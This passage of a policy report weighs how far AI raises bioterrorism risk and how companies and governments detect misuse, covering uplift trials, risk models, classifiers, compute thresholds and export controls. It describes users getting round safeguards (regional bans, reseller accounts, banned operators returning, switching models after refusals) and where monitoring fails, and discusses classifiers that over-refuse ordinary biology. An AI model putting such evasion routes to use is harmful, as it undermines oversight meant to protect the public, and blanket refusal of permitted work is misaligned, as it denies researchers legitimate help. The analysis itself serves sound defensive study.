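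These tests assessed written plans. Lab work might have exposed further errors, or the experts might have corrected the existing ones after a failed attempt. Speed alone could matter, because someone who works faster can try more often. Joe Torres, another senior author of the Active Site trial, says the field still lacks good data on whether AI most helps experienced biologists or people unusually skilled at using AI.

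Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, that success is harder to define in original research than in a known procedure, and that the work needs closer oversight. Even Active Site's novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. As a result, no practical trial of trained scientists exists to compare with it.

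### From a trial result to an estimate of risk

A rise in the number of capable people does not translate directly into a number of attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, offers a way to connect them. He considers one scenario, in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic, and estimates

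expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *S* × *R* × *E* × *D*.

*A* is the number of people in a group, and *L* is the share of them able to make a virus in a laboratory. *S* is the share whom nobody would catch or stop, *R* the share of the remaining people who would try in a given year, *E* the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and *D* the number of deaths if it does. Righetti does the calculation for three groups and adds the results.

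In his AI scenario, a trial has shown that models let another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel has rated AI-written attack plans satisfactory. His central estimates for the main inputs that change are as follows.

| Group | People | Able to make a virus: now → with AI | Would try each year, per million: now → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
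| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Bachelor's degrees in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti estimates that an attempt has about a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, which would likely kill 2.5 million people. In the AI scenario, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These yearly figures come from simulations that use a range of values for each input, so multiplying the central estimates gives somewhat different numbers.

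With AI, expected deaths could be anywhere from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with a median of 8,000 deaths in the AI scenario and a similarly wide range. Their rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but they had all seen the same model, and there are too few past attacks to check any of their estimates.

If we multiply the first two columns of figures by the attempt rates and ignore arrests, people with doctorates account for a little over half of the expected attempts today but only about a tenth in the AI scenario. Most of the added risk in the model therefore comes from graduates without laboratory training, the group for whom the dispute over hands-on skill matters most. If AI helps only trained biologists, the risk rises much less.

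A rough calculation from the Active Site trial's success counts suggests that mid-2025 models raised the completion rate by no more than about 7 percentage points, which is below Righetti's threshold of 10. The trial also suggests that his starting assumption, that 1 per cent of graduates could make a virus, may be too low, since 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks. However, those tasks were simpler than making a virus, and the participants were mostly students. Righetti writes in his METR post that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement before the trial.

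Experts also dispute how many capable people would try. Sceptics point to the rarity of past attacks as evidence that *R* is low, which laboratory trials cannot test. A tenfold error in *R* changes the estimated deaths tenfold, as does a tenfold error in *L*. Righetti's estimate of deaths in a single epidemic is also uncertain, ranging from 100,000 to 10 million. His scenario leaves out attacks by states and attacks with diseases that do not spread between people, which need separate estimates.

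The price of inference can affect *L*, although it is not one of the six inputs, by changing the share of people who have access to a capable model. Suppose a trial finds that AI enables another 10 per cent of its users to make a virus. *L* for graduates as a whole then rises by 1 percentage point if a tenth of them can use such a model, and by 10 points if all of them can.

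## What can AI companies detect, and does detection keep up with growing use?

A company that hosts a capable model can check every biology question its users ask. Automatic checks have become cheap enough for this, so growth in use alone is unlikely to overwhelm them. Companies have more trouble telling dangerous biology from ordinary research and keeping out people they have already banned. Nobody monitors the models that people run on their own machines.

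### Layers of monitoring

Developers train hosted models to refuse some requests. The model can use only the current conversation to decide, and a refusal stops one answer without necessarily alerting anyone at the company. A misuse classifier separately checks the same conversation, so it can catch requests that the model should have refused but didn't.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company writes rules that separate the requests it wants to block from those it wants to allow, then trains a classifier on examples produced from those rules. When the classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the system sends it to the less capable Opus 5 instead.

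A check on single conversations can miss a project spread over many of them, because each question may look harmless on its own, so companies also review whole accounts. A company can also compare where customers connect from and whether they share servers with accounts it has banned. This kind of review requires stored conversations, but some business customers have contracts under which the AI company stores none, perhaps to protect trade secrets or medical records. Anthropic now argues that it cannot offer advanced biology safely without keeping at least some records.

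Human investigators can add information from outside the conversation, such as a laboratory's publications, funding and military ties. Their work is slow and expensive, so the company needs automatic checks to flag accounts for them to review.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have trusted access programmes and also monitor accounts in general, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public, while only vetted users get Mythos, whose safeguards allow more work in the life sciences and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company is setting up a programme with the US government for professional life scientists and has enrolled the first participants.

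Each of these layers works only within a single company's service. A company has no record of what its users ask a competitor's model unless the competitor shares that information.

### Five cases among working scientists

The best public evidence of what monitoring finds is a report Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. Its biology section describes five cases, and Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

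The users were working scientists who had got round the rules that limit Claude to certain countries. Three of the cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim the scientists intended harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, that is, altering the virus to give it new or stronger properties. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic's investigators looked further because the researchers named in the application appeared to be civilians, while the work was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists.

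Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks that had supplied access. It also told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days and was using new accounts under new identities within weeks. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

In the second case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so all the exchanges were with two of its weakest. The company judges that Claude mainly gave clerical help with study design and data analysis, and that a stronger model would have helped much more. The classifiers seem to have limited this help, but they did not stop the project.

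Classifiers blocked nothing in the third case. In about an hour, a user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, which is how some vaccines are made. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Reviewing an account's history works poorly in such cases because it mixes the activity of many people.

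The two toxin projects also went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep known weapons of catastrophic potential away from novices, but these researchers were looking for new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. Anthropic banned both accounts for breaking its regional rules, not for the biology, so the researchers might still have their accounts if they had worked in a permitted country.

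Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harmful use. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 as potentially concerning, which goes further than Anthropic's account.

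### What the cases are worth as evidence

All these figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them because the company withheld the names. The five cases don't give a detection rate, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish and couldn't report misuse it failed to notice. The cases also support Anthropic's argument that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it runs such programmes.

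Several scientists doubt that the research was sinister. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody can tell from the cases what connection, if any, the work had to a weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications and funding, and whether their country has an active programme. He added that a military institute's involvement proves little, because the US military also studies infectious diseases that threaten its troops.

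The virologist Kristian Andersen told the journal Science that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' Greek account of the dispute, *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, thought scientists could have done all the work in these cases without AI, though he accepted that AI makes such work possible for more people. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, quotes Eloit but sides with Anthropic. He objects that the critics overlook how the users tried to hide their identities, which he does not think conscientious researchers would do.

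Koblentz thinks secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but it can also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. The second explanation deserves a good deal of weight, because a scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude at all. It fits less well when a user is vague about the subject of the research, as in the fifth case.

Even the user may not know the purpose of the work. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A company that knew its users' intentions perfectly would have cleared the researchers who believed this. People who openly state a harmful purpose are much easier to catch, but Anthropic regards such openness as a sign that they are not very sophisticated.

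There is some independent evidence of misuse that companies missed, though not in biology. The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants using several leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for combat operations and weapons engineering. Companies might also miss a biological plot, so the absence of a known one on their systems is only mildly reassuring.

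### When one company refuses and another answers

The platform in the first case passed requests to other companies' models when Claude refused them. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say which models these were or whether they answered.

A user who is refused by one model can try another, so a refusal protects the public only as well as the most permissive model of similar ability. The company that refuses then has a record of the question but not of the answer, and the company that answers may see only one technical request, without the user's earlier questions. Either company might reasonably conclude from its own records that there was little to worry about.

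Sharing information can repair some of this, but Anthropic told the other companies what it had found only at the end of an investigation, when users had already received the answers. Agreeing beforehand on what to refuse would help more. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) propose such a minimum standard in *BioTIER* and have set up a public tracker that compares what different models refuse and answer. Joining is voluntary. In a LinkedIn post that Gounder quotes, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that no US government policy even requires developers to assess their models for biological risks at the level of national security.

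### A hundred culprits among a million flags

Suppose that 1.2 billion people use hosted models each week and that one in 10 million of them, or 120 people, wants to misuse biology. A classifier that flags 90 per cent of those 120 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 108 malicious users and about 1.2 million other people. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when malicious users are so rare.

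The classifier flags 108 of the 120 malicious users. It also flags about 1.2 million innocent ones, so only about one flag in 11,000 is right. If an investigator needed an hour for each flagged user, the company would need 30,000 full-time investigators.

Making the classifier more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught all 120 malicious users, only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. Reducing false flags helps far more, and one way to do that is to review accounts over time. Suppose the company investigates only users whom the classifier flags in two separate weeks. If the classifier's mistakes are random, the chance of an innocent user being flagged twice is 0.1 per cent of 0.1 per cent, so the number of innocent users investigated drops from 1.2 million to about 1,200. The company still finds 97 of the 120 malicious users, and about one in 13 of the users it investigates is malicious.

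In practice, classifiers tend to flag the same people by mistake repeatedly. A virologist who asks about dangerous viruses this week will probably ask about them again next week. Suppose 100,000 of the false flags belong to biologists whose normal work sets off the classifier every week. If the company waits for a second flag, it rules out almost everyone except them, and the share of correct flags falls back to about one in 1,000.

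Trusted access can reduce this remaining group. If the company vets 90,000 of the 100,000 biologists and stops counting their flags, about 11,000 innocent users remain.

| Who is investigated | Malicious users | Innocent users | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone flagged once | 108 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Anyone flagged in two weeks, if mistakes are random | 97 | 1,200 | 1 in 13 |
| The same, if 100,000 biologists are flagged every week | 97 | 101,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
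| The same, after vetting 90,000 of the biologists | 97 | 11,000 | 1 in 110 |

Fewer than 300 investigators could handle the last group if each case took an hour. That would be a large team, but a possible one for a company of this size.

The example assumes that none of the vetted biologists is malicious. Righetti estimates that people with doctorates account for about half of the expected attempts today, so a company that stopped monitoring vetted users would miss an important source of risk. It could instead investigate them only when their behaviour doesn't fit their declared work.

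In a 30-day review, Anthropic searched only institutions it distrusted, and most of what it found was still ordinary science. This gives a rough idea of the problem in practice, but it doesn't measure how common malicious users are in the general public. If they are ten times rarer than in the example, every share in the last column becomes roughly ten times smaller.

### What false flags cost biologists

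A mistaken flag is serious when the company responds by banning the user. Anthropic's switch to a weaker model does less damage because the user still gets an answer, but it can make the best models useless for a whole profession.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It knew this would stop many harmless questions, but it didn't want to delay the model's other uses by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. AI researchers soon complained, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August 2026 the company introduced a retrained classifier that, in its tests, switched users to a weaker model for biology-related reasons about 85 per cent less often. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, as well as doctors and nurses.

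Professional biologists gained much less, because the new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional research or drug development. The company says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it did not publish the share that the classifier misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, the company gave up to make the model more useful.

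A classifier could make finer distinctions than "biology" and "not biology". Marshall and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio, divide biological questions into three categories and recommend a different rule for each.

| Category | Test questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk, with potential for catastrophe | 249 | No general users |
| Biomedical research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
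| Harmless biology, including basic questions on risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 questions, and reviewers had to agree on each one after three rounds. The questions vary in tone, length and the skill they imply, so that a model can't do well by refusing whatever contains an alarming word. The test also includes questions that a model should answer, so a model that refuses everything can't get a perfect result.

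Better classifiers may reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness, but probably won't remove it. Marshall and colleagues cite a comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. They also cite work in which further training reduced mistaken refusals without making the model less safe.

The middle category is the difficult one, because the right response depends on who is asking, which a classifier can't determine from the text alone. Several of Anthropic's cases seem to belong there, and checking the users' credentials might not have resolved them either. The bird-flu researcher, for example, worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Confirming that someone is a scientist at a real laboratory doesn't establish what the laboratory will do with the results.

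Amodei hopes to rely partly on existing controls. He told an audience in June that pharmaceutical companies handle dangerous material all the time, and that AI companies can "piggyback on those protocols". This should work well for large drug firms, but a small university laboratory or a new company may have fewer such procedures and could wait longer for access.

### Does growing use outrun monitoring?

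The cost of running classifiers has fallen even faster than the cost of running the models they protect. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that its first such system added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed for inference and raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, reports an improved system that refuses only 0.05 per cent of traffic. Anthropic put the extra computation for this system at about 1 per cent.

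Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. A very cheap check covers every exchange by reusing calculations the main model has already made, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier. On a $10 agent run, checking would have added $2.37 under the earlier system and adds about 10 cents under the two-stage one. These figures also come from Anthropic, which has not given a cost for the broader classifier on Fable 5.

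The cost of checking is a percentage of the cost of inference, so it falls whenever inference gets cheaper. If use grows 13-fold in a year and the cost of each answer falls 13-fold, the company spends the same total on classifiers. The claim that monitoring falls behind is therefore weak for automatic checks on hosted models.

The number of false flags grows with the number of exchanges, so unless classifiers keep improving, a tenfold rise in use means about ten times as many flags to review. If 0.05 per cent of requests were wrongly refused at random, a person who sends 100 requests a week would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one refusal that week. An agent that sends 2,000 requests on the same person's behalf would have a 63 per cent chance. Most users would have a much lower chance, because refusals cluster among people who ask about sensitive subjects.

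AI models can do some of the reviewing. If a model read 50,000 tokens of history for each of the 1.2 million flagged users in the example, it would process 60 billion tokens a week, which would cost $60,000 at $1 per million tokens. Cheap inference therefore lets a company review far more accounts than human investigators could. Ambiguous cases would still be hard to judge, because the conversations don't contain the facts that would settle them.

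Large-scale abuse is easier to notice. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. At the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the accounts averaged more than 800 each, far more than one person would normally send. By contrast, the orthopoxvirus grant took an hour. As models improve, a user needs fewer exchanges to get useful help, so the company may have less of a pattern to find.

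A company's response has to be fast as well as affordable. Anthropic took several weeks to rewrite and retrain the Fable 5 classifier, less than the months that open-weight models take to catch up, but the banned operator needed only days to return. Cheaper computation does little to help catch returning operators, because the company has to recognize that a new customer is one it has already banned. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would also slow access for everyone else and require the company to collect more personal data.

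### Rented open-weight models and private machines

A company that hosts an open-weight model and sells its answers could use most of Anthropic's detection methods, because the requests and answers pass through its servers. A company that only rents out machines has the customer's payment details and can measure how heavily the machines are used, but it does not normally inspect what the customer's software is doing.

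Little is known about how many of these firms look for biological misuse. Anthropic believes that nobody, including these firms, had published such cases before, and Gounder notes that no US law required even Anthropic to build its classifier or publish its findings. The lack of reports could mean that the hosts find no misuse, don't look for it or don't disclose what they find.

Hosts also have weaker reasons to monitor. They compete mainly on price, so an overhead of 24 per cent would have been a serious disadvantage, but they can probably afford 1 per cent. The new system's low overhead depends partly on access to the model's internal calculations, which a host has if it runs the model itself. A larger obstacle is that a customer turned away by one host can get the same model from another, so a strict host loses the sale without preventing the use unless its competitors apply similar rules.

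Nobody monitors models run on private machines, which limits what better monitoring of hosted models can achieve. Suppose companies catch 90 per cent of the malicious users on their own systems, but half of all malicious users are on unmonitored ones. The companies then catch 45 per cent of all malicious users, and raising their detection rate to 99 per cent would increase that only to about 50 per cent. The real share on unmonitored systems is unknown, and strict monitoring of hosted models may increase it by pushing careful users away.

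Hosted models can also make unmonitored models more capable. In its research on distillation, Anthropic found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can help someone reach dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, even when few of those answers concern biology. The safeguards do not carry over to the new model. A company that blocks every dangerous biology question may therefore still contribute to a capable model without safeguards if it fails to notice someone collecting its model's answers to questions about programming and logic.

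## Can computing hardware show that a model is being misused?

Chips are physical objects that companies make, sell and supply with power, and governments already use them to identify the developers of very large models. It is much harder to use chips to detect misuse on a private machine, where nobody can read the conversations. One person's biology project uses too little computation to stand out, and that computation looks much the same as ordinary work.

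### Why governments count computation

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Barnett and Scher think this makes such projects fairly visible to other countries. The chips work best in a single data centre. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) notes that some of these data centres use so much electricity that they have begun to need their own large power plants.

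A regulator can also estimate the computation before a model exists, whereas nobody can test its abilities until it does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for large language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 50 billion parameters reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 33 trillion tokens of training. The H100, a common data-centre chip, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second. If each chip ran at half that speed, 10,000 of them would need about 23 days to complete the training.

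Computation is only a rough guide to danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A California bill that the governor vetoed set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. A dollar threshold exempts larger models each year as computation gets cheaper.

### Thresholds, export controls and identity checks

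The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model doesn't belong in this category. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-weight models have the same duties. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the category if its abilities match those of the most advanced models.

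Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that developers must address risks including biological incidents. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Later that month, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first binding requests for information, including some about how they monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. European law therefore addresses misuse, but it relies on companies to do their own monitoring, and the FLOP count only determines which companies must do it.

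Even for that purpose, the threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In September, the published text of *Article 51* still set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

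Training runs are growing, so the Commission's threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional. Better methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, because raising it would exempt a larger number of capable models and lowering it would make more ordinary developers comply.

A distilled model may also be much more capable than one would expect from the count. Developers must include the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the stronger model that produced the data. Generating two billion tokens of answers with a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token takes about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a tiny fraction of the threshold.

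The United States has restricted exports of its most powerful data-centre chips since 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Puri quotes American officials who cited threats from "both AI training and inference at scale". But the rules do not stop small-scale inference. Apple sells MacBook chips worldwide without such restrictions, and Puri bases the estimates for harmful campaigns on the V100, an older data-centre chip that the controls do not cover either.

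Export controls could still delay the spread of dangerous biological capabilities by slowing the developers of open-weight models. Chinese companies publish several of the leading open-weight models and might catch up with the best closed models sooner if they had more chips. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can observe how long the lag would be without the controls. Once a developer has published a model, the controls don't stop people who already have suitable hardware from running it.

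Anyone without suitable hardware can rent it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. An identity check could help investigators after an attack and make it harder for banned customers to return under another name. But the cloud company couldn't tell from the check whether a customer was using a model to write software or to plan an attack.

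### Ten million tokens

Inference takes about two FLOP per token for each active parameter, meaning each one that the model uses for that token. That is a third of what training takes, because the model doesn't have to work back through its calculations to adjust its parameters. A model with 50 billion active parameters that processes 10 million tokens therefore uses

2 × (5 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>7</sup> = 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

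That is one ten-millionth of the EU threshold. An H100 at half speed would need 34 minutes, but the job would often take longer because a chip that serves a single user works less efficiently.

Ten million tokens is a generous allowance for one person. The heaviest user in the Active Site trial used only 1.4 million in eight weeks, which is about five minutes of H100 time with a model of this size. Even a gaming card that generates 67 tokens a second could produce all 10 million in less than two days, without using enough electricity to draw the power company's attention.

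Ten million people would each have to use 10 million tokens to reach a combined 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A compute limit low enough to flag one of them would also flag all the others.

### Harmful campaigns and ordinary work

Puri examined whether governments could adjust their limits on computation to catch harmful uses of small models. Puri simulated four campaigns, none of them biological: phishing emails to a company's staff, a political botnet, voice-cloning fraud and fake nude images. Puri concluded that each campaign needed less computation than any of five ordinary business and research workloads.

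Puri's own figures don't fully support this. The simulated botnet writes between 50,000 and 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, using models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to between 10<sup>16</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. The table compares this calculation and the 10-million-token example with Puri's estimates for ordinary work.

| Use | Computation (FLOP) |
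|---|---|
| Transcribing calls for 8 hours in a 20-seat call centre | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for 8 hours | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of driving | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Political botnet | 10<sup>16</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Predicting 559 protein structures with AlphaFold | 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> |
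| 10 million tokens, 50 billion active parameters | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Training a recommendation system once | 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> |

The botnet needs more computation than the call centre or the email screening, but the email figure is probably too low. Puri assumes that 1,000 employees each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens, which makes 10 million tokens, but uses 800,000 in the calculation. With 10 million, email screening would take about as much computation as the smallest botnet.

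The overlap is enough to support Puri's main argument. A limit that stopped the botnet would also stop a laboratory from predicting a few hundred protein structures. Those predictions are the only biology in the comparison, so the study doesn't directly estimate how much computation a biological attacker would use.

### What large-scale use would reveal

Limits on computation are more useful against people who need a lot of it. If someone offered an unmonitored model with 50 billion active parameters to a million people, and each used 10 million tokens a month, the service would need 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a month. That would take about 770 H100s running at half their peak speed. The operator would have to buy or rent these chips, which could attract attention.

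The 500-step agent run described earlier reads 25 million tokens, which would take one H100 about an hour and a half. A group that wanted 1,000 such runs a day would also need about 60 chips. That is still a small order for a cloud company, but it is far more noticeable than a single gaming card.

Puri accepts that limits on computation can restrict harm that grows with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones. The harm from a biological attack may not depend on scale, since Puri thinks that someone could design a deadly pathogen with very little computation. Puri did not simulate that case, and the amount of computation needed probably depends on what the attacker uses AI for. A novice who wants laboratory advice needs few tokens, while a skilled group that generates thousands of designs and checks them by computer needs many more. Limits on hardware would hinder the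 skilled group more, at least until its computation became cheaper.

Pilz and colleagues likewise argue that overseeing the largest users of computation can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They assume that the worst dangers come from the most capable models and from large-scale use of them. They suggest that governments monitor large deployments and intervene quickly when a model causes harm. Such monitoring would cover the companies where a new biological ability is likely to appear first, but not the people who later run a smaller model with the same ability.

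### When a smaller model thinks for longer

Regulation based on training computation also becomes less reliable when developers can improve a model's answers by using more computation for inference. Ord cites an estimate from earlier research that a tenfold increase in inference often improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in training. As a rule of thumb, he treats each tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to a roughly fivefold increase in training (0.7 orders of magnitude).

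If a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, uses 10,000 times as much inference, the rule adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to the exponent, so the model performs about as well as one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a more cautious example, in which extra inference makes up for a hundredfold reduction in training. The paper still recommends training thresholds as a first filter, but not as a way to govern models after their release.

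These equivalences are averages, and many methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference. Ord notes that developers were quickly overcoming such limits, and that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra inference is also less likely to bring a smaller model fully level with a larger one in biology, where answers are harder to check.

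Regulators could try to count inference too, but Ord points out that they would then be regulating how people use a model, not only the model itself. The same model could be below the limit for one customer and above it for another. Ord also considers a lower threshold for models trained to use long reasoning. That rule would still apply to the model rather than its use, but it would be more complex and have no clear dividing line.

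This is less of a problem when the extra inference happens during training. Developers can have a model reason at length, keep its best answers and train a new model on them. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate these answers, including the discarded ones, but not the reasoning a model does for users after release.

If dangerous abilities required a lot of inference, open-weight models would be less of a threat. Someone who downloaded one would still have to pay for every long run, so Ord expects this to make open weights less useful to everyone, including attackers. But falling prices make this protection temporary. If the cost of a given capability keeps falling 5- to 13-fold a year, a task that is 10,000 times too expensive today will become affordable in roughly three and a half to six years.

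### Can inspectors tell what a chip is doing?

A treaty that limited the training of new models would need a way to check what data centres do with their chips. The operator of a large site might claim to be serving customers while secretly training a model. During a training run, thousands of chips must normally combine their results repeatedly, whereas small groups of chips can answer customers independently. Inspectors might therefore find signs of training in the traffic between chips, even without seeing the data itself.

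The distinction is less clear when training includes a lot of inference. Inference is also easier to spread across several sites, so inspectors who watch only the largest data centres could miss it. Barnett and Scher's 2025 research agenda includes, among its unanswered questions, how governments could monitor known chips and make sure that nobody uses them to break an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling computation requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of governance. It cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

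Even a perfect method of telling training from inference wouldn't identify biological misuse. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether a model is explaining how vaccines work or helping to plan an attack. To tell these apart, an inspector would need the text of the conversation or a trusted program that reads it on the machine. Such a program would in effect be a misuse classifier on privately owned hardware, and the owner would have to accept it.

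### Thresholds for biological design tools

Biological design tools need much less computation than frontier language models, so a threshold designed for chatbots misses them. The 2023 US executive order on AI therefore set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, against 10<sup>26</sup> for other models. Developers of biological models above the lower threshold had to tell the government about their plans, their safeguards against theft and any tests for dangerous abilities, but they did not have to withhold a model that appeared dangerous.

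Few tools came close to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written while the order was in force, Halstead found three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. He thought the requirement might apply to only one existing model, but expected the number to grow. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Training an early version of AlphaFold took 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the order's lower threshold. A single H100 at half speed could do the training arithmetic in less than three days. Based on Puri's figures, using AlphaFold takes between 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per protein structure, or a few seconds at most on the same chip.

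A lower threshold would cover more tools, but it might not identify the dangerous ones. Halstead explains that more training computation is a strong sign of greater ability among chatbots. The relationship is probably weaker among biological tools because they do such different jobs. A small model that predicts how a virus escapes immunity could be more worrying than a large one that predicts the shapes of harmless proteins.

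The developers are also harder to regulate. They include many research groups in several countries, and Halstead fears that some would move to avoid strict rules. Because most leading tools are open source, users can often remove safeguards, as Lukosiute did with a DNA model.

Testing the tools directly can be dangerous. Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps novices by asking it about things that experts already know, but a design tool may produce something new, and checking whether it works could mean making it. Halstead instead proposes that governments regularly review published research on existing tools, without running new experiments, and keep the results confidential. Such reviews could identify a dangerous small tool that any threshold would miss, but only after its developers had published their work.

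The EU's threshold excludes almost all of these tools. At the time of Halstead's analysis, no biological tool had reached 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission also generally excludes models that do only a narrow set of tasks, and gives the example of a weather model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The same reasoning would exclude a model that only designs proteins, though the Commission does not mention biology. Halstead expects the Act to cover future models that combine broad language abilities with advanced biology. But when an agent uses a separate design tool, the law may cover the language model that runs the agent and not the tool.

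## Which checks remain when the use of the model cannot be seen?

When someone runs a model on a private machine, authorities may still notice that person's other activities. An attacker has to obtain materials, build and test an agent, and release it, and these steps can leave evidence with suppliers, laboratories and hospitals. Checks at these points work regardless of which model gave the advice, but governments have been slow to set them up. The American rules on synthetic DNA, which a president first called for in 2023, will not take full effect until October 2027.

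### Four lines of defence

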